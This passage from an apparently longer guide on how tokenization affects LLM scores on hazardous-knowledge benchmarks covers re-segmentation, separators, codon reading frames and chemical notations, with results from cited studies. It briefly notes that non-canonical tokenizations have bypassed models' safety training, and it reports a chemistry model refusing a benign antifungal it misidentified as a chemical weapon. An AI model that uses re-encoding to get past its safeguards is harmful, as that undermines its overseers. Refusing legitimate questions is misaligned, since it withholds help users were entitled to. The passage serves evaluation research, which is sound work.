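In another experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama, this ability depended on the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the reply. Without a template, the share of common words in the output dropped from 79 to 7 percent. The evaluator should run this control on an instruction-tuned model with its template intact, because a base model's failure would be weak evidence about what it knows.

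The confusion with misspellings could matter more in chemistry than in prose. A model that "corrects" an English word usually gets the right word, but a one-character correction to a SMILES string can produce a different molecule.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, studied how three models process input split into single characters. They compared the models' internal states with the vocabulary and found that the models rebuild between 51 and 97 percent of the canonical tokens, depending on the model and test. Removing the rebuilt tokens from the early layers lowered accuracy substantially, so the models seem to use them. But the amount of rebuilding doesn't explain the differences between models. Llama 3.2 3B rebuilt more tokens than Qwen 2.5 7B on every test but lost 31 to 36 points of accuracy,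 while Qwen lost 2 to 9.

If models treat molecules the same way, character-level input may not remove a tokenization artifact. Given toluene in single characters, a model might reassemble *Cc*, the token that originally combined the methyl carbon with a ring carbon. This is speculation, since Yang and colleagues tested only general science and common-sense questions, but it is a reason not to treat an unchanged score as proof that segmentation was harmless.

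### Tasks that another segmentation made easier

Zheng and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on four tasks, which they chose because they expected the answers to depend on the exact characters of the text. One was the arithmetic test from the opening section. Accuracy rose on all four tasks with a non-canonical tokenization.

| Task | New segmentation | Default (%) | New (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | Single characters | 66.5 | 73.5 |
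| Finding words whose first letters spell an acronym | Single characters | 49.7 | 57.4 |
| Choosing the right description of a piece of code | Single characters | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | Groups of three from the right | 36.5 | 70.2 |

The arithmetic result has the clearest explanation. *IGC* (2025), which adds a calculator module to Llama 3.1 8B, points out that when digits are grouped from the left, which token holds the digit at a given place value depends on the number's length. In 8492079913, the last token holds only the units digit, 3, but with one more digit at the end it would hold the tens and units. Grouping from the right always puts the hundreds, tens and units in the last token.

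*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) had reported the same effect in two closed models. Adding commas to the numbers forced the tokenizer to group digits from the right and raised accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4 to 98.9 percent for GPT-4. This was a weaker test of segmentation because the commas changed the visible text, but Zheng and colleagues later got a large gain by changing only the token boundaries.

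The code result is the most relevant to hazardous-knowledge benchmarks because the cybersecurity part of WMDP also includes questions that require interpreting code. The result covers 4,800 questions in six programming languages, and the 14-point gain is large. The gain is also harder to explain, since a model shouldn't need to see individual letters to describe what a program does.

These gains don't extend to every task about characters, so splitting text into single characters may not help on every item that depends on spelling. CUTE, one of the 20 general benchmarks, tests whether models can manipulate letters, words and sentences, and the same Llama model lost 15.3 points on it at character level. Zheng and colleagues also report the four gains for only one model.

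### The space before the answer letter

Segmentation can also affect how the evaluator reads a model's answer. In many multiple-choice tests, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token. In most vocabularies, "D" with a leading space and "D" without one are different tokens. The evaluator can either end the prompt with a space and look up the letter alone, or end it at the colon and look up the letter with a leading space. Both spell "Answer: D", but only the second matches how the tokenizer would normally split that text.

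*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on MMLU with 15 models, and all of them scored higher when the space was part of the letter's token. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 points and were significant for all but two models. They also changed the ranking. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3 to 81.9 percent with the bare letter, but Qwen led by 83.2 to 82.6 with the space included. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, including the space raised Qwen's accuracy by more than 11 percent.

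The effect was smaller when the model reasoned before answering. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain fell from 2.5 points to a statistically insignificant 0.5. The effect disappeared when the options were labeled with numbers instead of letters, because the tokenizer makes the space before a digit a separate token in either case.

This problem arises only when the evaluator can read next-token probabilities, in practice mostly with open-weight models, and the gains on MMLU were small. But unlike a badly tokenized molecule, it can affect every question in the test. The evaluator should use the same convention for both forms of an item and report that convention, because a change between runs could look like an effect of re-encoding.

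### Interpreting gains and losses

Because the text is the same, a gain in accuracy after re-segmenting is strong evidence of a segmentation artifact. But on a hazardous-knowledge benchmark, the gain may also come from the model refusing fewer questions. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-canonical tokenizations bypassed models' safety training. The evaluator should count refusals separately in both conditions, because a drop in refusals could otherwise be mistaken for better reading.

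Gains can also come from repeated guessing. Jain and colleagues tried many random segmentations of each problem and counted it as solved if at least one led to a correct answer. Some programming problems could be solved only this way, but Jain and colleagues warn that four-option tests behave differently. A model that guesses independently on ten segmentations of a four-option question has about a 94 percent chance of being right at least once (1 − 0.75¹⁰). The right figure for WMDP is therefore the average accuracy over several segmentations.

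A drop in accuracy is much harder to interpret, because the unfamiliar tokens may have hurt the model more than the better segmentation helped it. Suppose re-segmenting removes an artifact that had lowered accuracy by 10 points, but the unfamiliar tokens lower it by 12. Accuracy then falls by 2 points even though the artifact is real. This could easily happen given the losses that Zheng and colleagues measured for Llama and OLMo on ordinary questions, so the comparison with control items is essential.

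A smaller change to the segmentation would reduce that problem. For a question about the groups in toluene, the evaluator could change Cc | 1 | cc | ccc | 1 to C | c | 1 | cc | ccc | 1, which separates the methyl group from the ring with one new cut. The evaluator could then compare this version with Cc | 1 | c | c | ccc | 1, which also adds one cut but puts it inside the ring, where it separates no groups. Both versions have six tokens and should be about equally unfamiliar. If accuracy over many such items is higher with the first version, the position of the cut is the likely cause. This design is untested, and it works only where the evaluator can say in advance which cut should matter.

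## Spacing, delimiting and chunking strings

An evaluator who can send only text to a model, through a chat window or any other public interface, can still influence where the tokenizer splits a string. Tokens normally do not cross spaces, so writing GATTACA as G A T T A C A separates every letter. However, the spaces also change the format of the string, so a change in accuracy can come from the format as well as the tokenization.

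### Choosing a separator

A separator often doesn't become a separate token. In most vocabularies, a space merges with the letter after it, so A C A becomes three tokens: "A", "C" with a leading space, and "A" with a leading space. The two A's are different tokens, and a model that compares or counts letters has to treat them as the same letter.

Spaces are nevertheless a common choice. *Comparing Reconstruction Attacks on Pretrained Versus Full Fine-tuned Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) uses them in preprocessing to make each DNA letter a separate token, but does not test their effect. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) compares spaces with slashes, as in /h/e/l/l/o/, so that no letter needs a token with a leading space. The models' internal states showed a consistent pattern with both separators, which suggests that the leading space does little harm when a model spells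 out a word.

The table shows what common separators typically do. Details differ between tokenizers.

| Separator | GATTACA written with it | Typical effect on the tokens | Where it can change the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | G A T T A C A | Every letter after the first carries a space | SMILES, where a space ends the molecule |
| Comma and space | G, A, T, T, A, C, A | The same, with commas in between | Chemical names, where commas separate position numbers |
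| Slash | /G/A/T/T/A/C/A/ | No leading spaces, but a slash may merge with a letter | SMILES, where a slash shows the geometry of a double bond |
| Newline | One letter per line | The newline is usually its own token | Code |
| Quotation marks and commas | "G", "A", "T", "T", "A", "C", "A" | Most letters stand alone | Code, where quotation marks enclose text |

Because of these differences, the evaluator should run the separated strings through the model's tokenizer before the test. If the tokenizer is closed, the evaluator can partly check the tokenization using the token counts that many services report. G A T T A C A should add about seven tokens to a request if each space merges with a letter, and about 13 if the spaces are separate tokens.

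### Counting letters in four formats

In an early demonstration of this method, *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) generated random strings made up of two letters, such as *abbab*, and asked GPT-4o mini how often one of the letters occurred. They presented each string in four formats: unseparated, with spaces, with commas and spaces, and as a list with every letter in quotation marks. The last format isolates the letters because the tokenizer groups the punctuation marks together rather than with the letters.

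The researchers used 1,000 strings per condition and ran each condition with and without step-by-step reasoning. In the reasoning runs, they prompted the model to go through the string and write down its running count. The table shows the percentage of strings in which the model counted the letter *a* correctly.

| Format | 10–20 letters, direct answer | 10–20 letters, reasoning | 30–40 letters, direct answer | 30–40 letters, reasoning |
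|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseparated | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0 | 55.4 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| Each letter isolated | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

With reasoning, isolating the letters of the shorter strings more than doubled accuracy. Spaces alone also put each letter in a separate token, but produced only a quarter of that gain. An evaluator who tried only spaces could therefore considerably underestimate a tokenization artifact.

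The gain also depends on whether the model can reason before it answers. On the longer strings, isolating the letters added 54 points with reasoning but only 1.5 points without it, probably because counting so many letters in one step was too hard in any format. Many multiple-choice evaluations ask for the answer letter immediately. If separators make no difference in such a test, the model may read the string better but still be unable to work out the answer in one step.

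The best format differed between models. With reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted the *a*'s in the longer strings correctly 50.6 percent of the time when the letters were unseparated, 87.3 percent when each letter was isolated and 91.4 percent with commas and spaces. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the isolated format made Claude's reasoning too long. It makes sense to try several separators on harmless made-up strings, then run the benchmark with only the one that the model handles best. Trying them all on the benchmark and reporting the highest score would count some lucky guesses as better handling of the text.

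Separators outside the string can also affect scores. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) varied the character between the solved examples in a prompt and found that the choice of character could put any of the tested models in the lead. Naming the separator in the prompt made the models more robust to this choice. It therefore makes sense to add a sentence such as "Spaces separate the letters of the sequence" to the re-encoded items and equivalent wording to the control items.

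### Whether segmentation explains the gain

Uzan and Pinter object to experiments of this kind because added separators introduce noise, make the text unlike the model's training data and lengthen the input. These side effects should mostly lower accuracy, so they can't easily explain GPT-4o mini's improvement. But a list of quoted letters could help for a reason unrelated to tokens, since it resembles program code and may prompt the model to process one entry at a time.

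Other evidence suggests that tokenization matters less for counting. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) asked eight models to count every letter in 10,000 ordinary words. Errors correlated only weakly with the number of tokens in a word (0.14 to 0.30, depending on the model). They correlated more strongly with the number of repeated letters, which is the word's length minus its number of different letters (0.45 to 0.72). Fu and colleagues concluded that tokenization is not the fundamental cause of the errors.

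The two findings are compatible. Fu and colleagues compared words split in the tokenizer's usual way, and letters are hidden inside the tokens of a three-token word much as they are in a two-token word. Zhang and colleagues compared letters hidden inside longer tokens with letters that each had their own token. We can infer little from a weak correlation across ordinary words about what happens when every letter gets its own token.

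A model can in principle count letters even when its tokens contain several letters each. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that the number of times a letter occurs in a string is the sum of its occurrences in the tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, splits *strawberry* into st | raw | berry, which contain zero, one and two *r*'s. A model that had learned these counts could add them without seeing individual letters. Whether a model has learned such counts for rare chemical or biological fragments has to be tested. The errors in Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggest that GPT-4o mini often had not learned them, even for simple strings. In the condition they examined, every wrong count on the unseparated strings was too low, as one would expect if the model missed letters inside tokens. The separated formats also produced some counts that were too high.

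### What newer models do

*SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested nine models on practical tasks that depend on individual characters. In the biology task, the models had to write the complementary strand of a DNA or RNA sequence, or convert a protein between one-letter and three-letter codes. The prompt supplied the conversion rules, so a wrong answer was very unlikely to come from missing domain knowledge.

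GPT-5 got 97 percent of the answers exactly right and GPT-4 got 32 percent. Four smaller models with 7 or 32 billion parameters scored between 0 and 2 percent. The large reasoning models did well by spelling out the strings in their reasoning, which in effect re-encodes the item. GPT-5 used about 2,360 tokens per answer, compared with 55 for GPT-4. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 86 percent at its low reasoning setting and 98 percent at its high one. But GPT-5 got only 40 percent of the answers exactly right when encoding and decoding ciphers, so character-level tasks were not solved in general.

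Separators should therefore help less when a strong model can reason at length. The evaluator should use the same reasoning setting for the comparison as for the safety evaluation, since an artifact that disappears at high effort may still lower a score at low effort.

Weak models may fail to improve simply because they give the same answer to most questions. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models counted letters with accuracy close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models gave the same answer, usually "1", to most questions. If a model does this on a benchmark, adding separators can't show whether it read the string, so the distribution of its answers is worth checking first.

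Direct tests of separated biological sequences are scarce. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) evaluated six general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They report that sequences separated by newlines gave over three times the alignment accuracy of continuous ones, and attribute this to tokenizers that merge several capital letters into one token. The result supports the method, but accuracy could still be poor in both formats. Without control items, the comparison also doesn't separate the effect of breaking up tokens from that of the layout.

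No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to give general-purpose models the same sequences split into single letters, groups of three and blocks of other sizes. The evidence above concerns harmless tasks, most of which require the model to handle each letter. It is unknown whether separators help a model recognize a molecule or a gene in a hazardous-knowledge question.

### Chunk size and the reading frame

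An evaluator can split a sequence into blocks instead of separating every letter. This keeps the input shorter, but the blocks can reveal part of the answer. Cells read the protein-coding part of a gene in codons, groups of three letters that each stand for an amino acid or a stop signal. The same letters can be divided into threes in three ways, called reading frames, depending on where the first group starts. Finding the right frame is often part of the question.

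A test item might give the made-up sequence CATGGCCAAATAA and ask, "If translation starts at the first ATG, which amino acid comes second?" The options are alanine, glycine, proline and lysine. The model has to find ATG, read the next three letters, GCC, and recall that they code for alanine.

| Form | Sequence as written | Second complete group of three |
|---|---|---|
| Single letters | C A T G G C C A A A T A A | None |
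| Threes in the right frame | C ATG GCC AAA TAA | GCC, alanine (correct) |
| Threes shifted to start at the first letter | CAT GGC CAA ATA A | GGC, glycine |
| Threes shifted to start at the third letter | CA TGG CCA AAT AA | CCA, proline |
| Fours | CATG GCCA AATA A | None |

Splitting the sequence into threes from the correct starting point does the first two steps for the model, so the model only has to recall what GCC means. A rise in accuracy with this form alone is therefore not evidence of a segmentation artifact. It is easy to leak the reading frame by accident, because a program that inserts a space after every third letter produces the correct frame whenever the sequence begins with ATG. Blocks of six, which Li and von Werra use for their Carbon model, have the same problem because six is a multiple of three.

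The remedy is to test the model on all these forms and compare its accuracy. In an invented example, a model answers 45 percent of these questions correctly in their original form, 70 percent with single letters, 68 percent with fours, 66 percent with shifted threes and 85 percent with threes in the right frame. The forms that don't show the frame all improve accuracy by 21 to 25 points, which suggests a reading problem, though this depends on the result on the control items. The further 15 points with the right frame probably come from the leak. If the other forms had stayed near 45 percent and only the right frame had reached 85, the model would know the codons but have trouble finding the frame.

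Shifted threes have the same number of blocks as threes in the right frame, five in this example, so they control well for the unfamiliar layout, but they may mislead the model. The glycine and proline options show this, because a model that reads the blocks as codons will choose one of them more often. Fours are less likely to mislead, but they aren't perfectly neutral. A cut after every fourth letter falls on a codon boundary once every 12 letters, and in this example that happens directly before GCC. The position of the start codon should therefore vary across items, so that the shared boundary isn't always next to the codon being tested.

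The spaces also set only a minimum number of cuts, because the tokenizer may split the blocks further. It may keep ATG whole but split GCC into G | CC, so that two blocks of equal length become different numbers of tokens. The evaluator should record the tokens for every form and check that the tokenizer splits shifted and unshifted three-letter blocks about equally often.

Other features can leak in the same way. The enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA at GAATTC, so a question about where it cuts becomes much easier if those six letters form their own block. Block boundaries should not depend on the feature that the question asks about. Splitting a sequence into single letters meets this condition for any question, so it is the best default for short sequences.

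### What to space in the control items

To measure how much the separators themselves reduce accuracy, the evaluator should space out a word that the model must read to answer the control item. For example, the 13-letter sequence above could be paired with the question "What is the main product of a mitochondrion?", with the last word written as *m i t o c h o n d r i o n*. Spacing out an unimportant word such as *main* would underestimate the effect, and spacing out the whole question would overestimate it.

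Each chunked form needs its own control, because splitting a word into blocks may disturb it more or less than splitting it into single letters. In blocks of three, the control word *mitochondrion* becomes *mit och ond rio n*. A multi-word phrase is less suitable because the added spaces would hide the boundaries between its words.

As with direct re-cutting, separators usually disturb an ordinary word more than a sequence. The word may go from one or two tokens to 13, and the sequence from about seven to 13. This difference makes the artifact look larger than it is. Choosing words that the tokenizer already splits into several pieces reduces this bias.

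If the string appears in the answer options, all the options should have the same separators, in both groups of items. Otherwise, one option's different layout could make the model more or less likely to choose it, regardless of the model's knowledge.

### How the re-encoding can fail

The most serious failure is a change of meaning. In SMILES, a space ends the molecule, so a program given C C O instead of CCO (ethanol) may read only the first C, which represents methane. A language model may still recognize ethanol, but the item no longer has one clear answer. Separating every letter would also split two-letter symbols such as Cl (chlorine). Spacing can matter just as much in chemical names. *Methyl butyrate* is an ester of butyric acid, but *methylbutyrate*, without the space, refers to a salt or ester of a different acid. For molecules, a quoted list of whole atoms and symbols is safer,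 with a sentence that explains the format.

Transcription errors can come from the evaluator or the model. A person who spaces 200 letters by hand will sometimes drop one, so a program should insert the separators, then remove them and check that the result matches the original. The model can also lose letters while it works. In one failed run that Zhang and colleagues print, GPT-4o mini went through an unseparated 20-letter string character by character but read three consecutive *a*'s as two, and reported a count of five instead of six. Having the model copy the string back can help detect such errors. If the answer is a sequence, the scoring program should remove any separators from it, or it may reject correct answers because of their format.

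Finally, separators lengthen the input by an amount that depends on whether they merge with the letters. For the longer DNA sequences that Wang measured, one token per letter would raise GPT-2's token count by 36 percent. If every separator were also a token, the count would be 2.7 times the original. The model's reasoning can also get longer, as may have happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The evaluator should check that no answer stops at the token limit, because the scoring program would mark a truncated answer wrong even if the model had read the sequence correctly.

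## Swapping chemical and biological notations

Separators work poorly for molecules because they can change the meaning of a SMILES string. But molecules can be written in several other notations, and software can translate between most of them, so an evaluator can rewrite the molecule in an item without changing the question. The new notation gives the model different tokens, which could remove a segmentation artifact. It also changes how familiar the text is and how much of the relevant information is explicit in it, so a change in accuracy is harder to interpret than with the earlier methods.

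### One molecule in several notations

The table shows L-alanine, an amino acid found in proteins. Alanine has two forms, L and D, which have the same atoms and bonds but are mirror images of each other.

| Notation | L-alanine | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| SMILES | `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O` | Letters are atoms, parentheses enclose branches, and the @ sign shows handedness |
| Randomized SMILES | `N[C@@H](C)C(=O)O` | The same rules, starting from another atom |
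| SELFIES | `[C][C@H1][Branch1][C][N][C][=Branch1][C][=O][O]` | Bracketed symbols that always decode to a valid molecule |
| InChI | `InChI=1S/C3H7NO2/c1-2(4)3(5)6/h2H,4H2,1H3,(H,5,6)/t2-/m0/s1` | Layers for the formula, connections, hydrogens and handedness |
| IUPAC name | (2S)-2-aminopropanoic acid | Systematic name built from parts |
| Common name | L-alanine | Has to be memorized |
| MolJSON | Six entries such as `{"id":"C1","element":"C"}` and five such as `{"source":"C1","target":"C2","order":1.0}` | Explicit lists of atoms and bonds |

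A molecule has many valid SMILES strings because the writer can start at any atom. Canonical SMILES uses fixed rules to select one of them, while randomized SMILES lists the atoms in a different order each time. The symbol for handedness depends on this order, so L-alanine has one @ in the first row and two in the second.

SELFIES can also be misread, because the symbol after a branch marker gives the length of the branch. The `[C]` after `[Branch1]` is therefore not an atom, which is why the example contains five carbon symbols although L-alanine has only three carbons.

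The experiments below also use DeepSMILES, a variant of SMILES without opening parentheses or paired ring digits, and Chemical Markup Language (CML), which lists atoms and bonds explicitly, as MolJSON does, but in XML.

### Converting molecules and checking the result

RDKit can write a molecule as canonical SMILES, randomized SMILES or InChI, and small open-source libraries produce SELFIES and DeepSMILES. Names are harder to generate. Baker, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Molecular String Representation Preferences in Pretrained LLMs*, looked them up in PubChem and used a neural translation program for molecules that had no name there. Such a program can produce a plausible name for the wrong molecule, so every conversion needs a round-trip check:

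1. Read the original string into a program that stores the molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds.
2. Write the graph in the new notation.
3. Read the new string back into a graph, using OPSIN for systematic names.
4. Calculate the InChIKey, a short fixed-length code derived from the InChI, for both graphs, and accept the conversion only if the two codes match.

The check compares molecules instead of strings because, as *MolReps* (Deng and Morris, 2026) points out, one molecule can have several valid IUPAC names and CML documents.

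A mistake in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* shows why the check is useful. The paper's table of notations also uses L-alanine and gives the correct systematic name, but its SMILES with handedness, `C[C@@H](N)C(=O)O`, is D-alanine. The first part of the InChIKey, which covers the atoms and their connections, is identical for both forms, so the evaluator has to compare the whole code.

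Even a full InChI match can miss a change from one tautomer to another, because many tautomers have the same standard InChI. Tautomers are forms of a molecule that differ in the position of a hydrogen atom. For a question about them, the evaluator should also compare canonical SMILES strings that include handedness.

Language models are no substitute for conversion software. Deng and Morris trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 on conversions between notations for 200 molecules. Among valid outputs, the share that encoded the right molecule rose from 4 to 75 percent on new conversions of molecules that appeared in training. On 20 unfamiliar molecules, the share of outputs that were valid rose from 20 to 58 percent, but the share of those that encoded the right molecule fell from 3.9 to 3.1 percent.

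### How accuracy varies with the notation

*Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* introduces MolRepBench, which tests 16 models on eight chemistry tasks with the molecules written in nine notations. The models range from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3, counted separately with and without reasoning, to two closed mid-tier models, GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. All the molecules come from general chemistry collections, so the results are not direct evidence about hazardous knowledge.

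To find the best notation for a model on a task, the researchers used a paired bootstrap to compare the notation with the highest average score against each of the others. They drew 10,000 random samples of the test questions, with repeats, each as large as the original test, and calculated the difference in score between the two notations on each sample. Any notation they could not distinguish from the top scorer at the 95 percent level counted as tied for best.

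The table counts these wins. One task, estimating molecular properties, has four separate measures, which gives 11 measures for each of the 16 models and 176 combinations in total. (The paper's text gives the total as 128, which doesn't match its own table.)

| Notation | All combinations (of 176) | Counting atoms (of 16) | Matching a description (of 16) | Telling isomers apart (of 16) | Typical number of tokens |
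|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CML | 81 | 9 | 1 | 14 | Among the longest |
| MolJSON | 75 | 9 | 3 | 13 | Among the longest |
| InChI | 72 | 12 | 9 | 1 | Among the longest |
| Canonical SMILES | 66 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 28 |
| IUPAC name | 64 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 47 |
| SMILES with handedness | 63 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 36 |
| Randomized SMILES | 38 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 30 |
| DeepSMILES | 30 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 25 |
| SELFIES | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 101 |

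On average, nearly three notations shared each win, so the overall ranking of the top six is not very informative. The differences between tasks are much clearer. Explicit lists of atoms and bonds did best for deciding whether two strings represent the same molecule. For choosing the molecule that matches a description, IUPAC names were among the best for all 16 models.

The success of IUPAC names is less impressive than it looks. The matching task had only 78 questions, and canonical SMILES tied for first place with 13 models. The descriptions also often include fragments of systematic names, so a model could sometimes match words without working out the structure. An item in a hazardous-knowledge benchmark could have the same weakness if a converted name repeats a word from the question or the correct option.

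### Four reasons for a difference

Accuracy can change between notations because of segmentation, familiarity, information that the new notation makes explicit, or information that it loses. GPT-5.4-Mini's results on three tasks help separate these causes. For functional groups, the table gives an F1 score, which is 1 if the model finds every group with no false alarms. Hydrogen-bond donors are, roughly, the nitrogen and oxygen atoms that carry a hydrogen.

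| Notation | Atom counts correct (%) | Functional groups (F1) | Hydrogen-bond donor counts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical SMILES | 81.5 | 0.85 | 81.0 |
| SELFIES | 40.5 | 0.52 | 19.5 |
| InChI | 100 | 0.62 | 68.2 |
| IUPAC name | 91.0 | 0.74 | 73.0 |
| CML | 99.5 | 0.72 | 98.0 |
| MolJSON | 100 | 0.80 | 79.5 |

Segmentation may explain some errors with SMILES. Baker and colleagues report that GPT-4o miscounted the carbons in `NNc1nncc2ccccc12`. Its tokenizer cuts the string into NN | c | 1 | nn | cc | 2 | cc | ccc | 12, which puts the eight carbons in four tokens. GPT-4o counted correctly when given the systematic name, phthalazin-1-ylhydrazine. But separating the atoms is not enough. SELFIES puts each atom in its own brackets, yet GPT-5.4-Mini counted atoms only half as accurately as with SMILES, perhaps because some SELFIES symbols look like atoms but aren't. The number of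 tokens is also a poor guide to accuracy, since DeepSMILES is the shortest notation and CML, which performed best most often, is among the longest.

Familiarity may partly explain why models do better with some notations than others, but it can't be the whole explanation. Baker and colleagues searched Dolma, an open collection of training text, for mentions of the five notations in their study, and found that IUPAC accounted for 43 percent and SMILES for 36 percent. Familiarity should therefore favour those two. Yet MolJSON won more often than canonical SMILES, even though it appeared in April 2026, after the release of every model in MolRepBench. Familiarity may still have helped MolJSON, because only its particular layout was new. The models had surely seen a lot of JSON, and public databases such as PubChem already offered molecules in other JSON formats.

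Specialized models provide stronger evidence that familiarity with a notation matters. ChemDFM-R is Qwen 2.5 14B further trained on chemistry text, presumably with the same tokenizer. The training raised accuracy on matching descriptions from 27 to 80 percent with SMILES. On functional groups, the F1 score rose from 0.21 to 0.56 with canonical SMILES but fell from 0.24 to 0.20 with MolJSON. When asked to write molecules in CML, MolJSON or InChI, ChemDFM-R produced no valid ones. If the tokenizer is the same, segmentation can't explain these changes. An evaluator who re-encodes SMILES items for a chemistry-tuned model may therefore see a drop that reflects only the model's training.

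Adding solved examples to the prompt can reduce the disadvantage of an unfamiliar notation, but it is hard to tell why. Baker and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict how strongly molecules interact with water. Without examples, its typical error was 12.2 with SELFIES and 3.8 with SMILES. With five examples in the same notation, it was about 1.6 with both. The examples may have taught GPT-4o to read SELFIES. However, the researchers chose example molecules similar to the one in question and gave their correct values, so GPT-4o could also have estimated the answer from those values.

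InChI's perfect atom counts are probably due to the molecular formula at the start of the string, from which the model can copy the answer. GPT-5.4-Mini did much worse with InChI than with SMILES on functional groups, which it has to work out from the connections. How InChI strings are split into tokens and how familiar the model is with them don't depend on the question, so these factors can't by themselves explain why InChI led on one task and trailed on the other.

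CML and MolJSON differ in a similar way. In the paper's examples, both list every atom except hydrogen, but only CML records how many hydrogens each atom carries. GPT-5.4-Mini counted hydrogen-bond donors correctly for 98 percent of molecules with CML and about 80 percent with MolJSON, no better than with SMILES. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct for 92 percent with CML and 58 percent with MolJSON. An evaluator who switched from SMILES to CML might credit the gain to better tokenization, even though CML's hydrogen counts supply part of the answer.

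A conversion can also lose information. MolRepBench's canonical SMILES omits handedness, so both forms of alanine become `CC(N)C(=O)O`, and no model could answer a question about the difference. Charge may also have been lost. Models did badly with IUPAC names and SELFIES when they had to recognize a molecule that had gained or lost a proton, and many scored at the level of random guessing. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* attributes this to the two notations not showing charge. That explanation is doubtful because both can show it. The name *acetic acid* becomes *acetate* when the molecule loses a proton, and SELFIES has the symbol `[O-1]`. Either the conversion dropped the charge, which a round-trip check would have revealed, or the models failed to read it.

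A swap might also change whether the model answers. In a MolRepBench task that required a molecule matching a description, the chemistry model Ether0 misidentified pneumocandin, an antifungal drug, as a chemical weapon and refused. Refusals therefore need a separate count, as with re-segmented items.

### Rewriting a molecule within one notation

Rewriting a SMILES string as another valid SMILES string for the same molecule avoids some of these problems, because the notation stays the same and the new string need not add any facts about the molecule. The table shows four ways to rewrite toluene.

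| Form | Toluene | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | `Cc1ccccc1` | |
| Randomized | `c1ccc(C)cc1` | The order of the atoms |
| Kekulized | `CC1=CC=CC=C1` | The ring has alternating single and double bonds instead of lowercase letters |
| Renumbered ring | `Cc7ccccc7` | The arbitrary digit that marks where the ring closes |
| Explicit bonds | `C-c1:c:c:c:c:c:1` | Bonds that SMILES normally leaves out |

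*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, which introduces the ChemIQ benchmark, tests the effect of atom order. In one task, o3-mini received two SMILES strings for the same molecule and had to match each atom in one to its counterpart in the other. At the high reasoning setting, it solved 52 percent of the problems when both strings were fully randomized and 69 percent when the strings started at random atoms but otherwise followed the canonical rules. These partly canonical strings often share long runs of identical characters, so the model could match some atoms without considering the molecule's structure.

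A similar shortcut affected another ChemIQ task, counting the bonds between two marked atoms. Randomizing the strings reduced o3-mini's performance by about 40 percent. The canonical strings always began with one of the marked atoms, so the position of the other often revealed the distance. Randomizing the input made little difference when o3-mini had to write a molecule's systematic name. Both large drops came from tasks with a shortcut in the easier form, so they are poor evidence for a segmentation artifact, even though randomizing also moves the token boundaries.

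*MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 open-weight models on 5,111 questions about the structure of 849 molecules. Software can calculate the answers exactly, so they don't depend on facts that a model might have memorized. The best model, GPT-OSS 120B at its high reasoning setting, scored 47.5 percent. The researchers randomized and Kekulized the text strings representing the molecules, each independently with probability one half, and renumbered the rings for some models. The ten best models all did worse on the altered strings.

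The result for renumbered rings is the most informative about tokenization. Changing a 1 to a 7 should leave most token boundaries in place, at least if the tokenizer gives digits their own tokens, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the models rely on the usual numbering. Results for Kekulized strings are harder to interpret, because Kekulization changes the tokens and also requires the model to recognize the ring as aromatic. Bartmann and colleagues found that some models judged aromaticity from the lowercase letters, which Kekulized strings lack. Others determined handedness from the @ signs alone, which is a mistake, as the two SMILES strings for L-alanine show.

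Models trained only on chemistry can also be sensitive to atom order. In *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) examined a version of MolFormer trained only on canonical SMILES. Valid strings with a different atom order shifted its internal states more than invalid strings did. The researchers traced the shift largely to features that track a token's position in the string.

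Writing bonds explicitly comes closest to a test of segmentation. In the SMILES string for toluene, a hyphen after the first letter prevents Llama 3's awkward token *Cc*. Unlike added spaces, the hyphen leaves the string valid. Baker and colleagues proposed this rewriting and compared it with spaces and commas on five property-prediction tests, using GPT-4o with five solved examples. Spaces made the predictions worse on all five tests. Explicit bonds made them better on three and worse on two, mostly by small amounts.

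Baker and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about tokenization from this. The evidence is thin, since each test had between 65 and 194 molecules. Predicting a property such as solubility may also require only a rough idea of the molecule, in which case reading individual atoms better would hardly improve the score. Nobody appears to have tried explicit bonds on questions that require an exact reading, where a segmentation artifact is more likely.

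### What a name gives away

Replacing a notation with a name affects recall as well as reading, and the name can also contain a hint. Drug names have standardized endings that indicate their class, such as *-cillin* for a group of antibiotics, so a model can sometimes choose the right option for a drug it knows nothing about.

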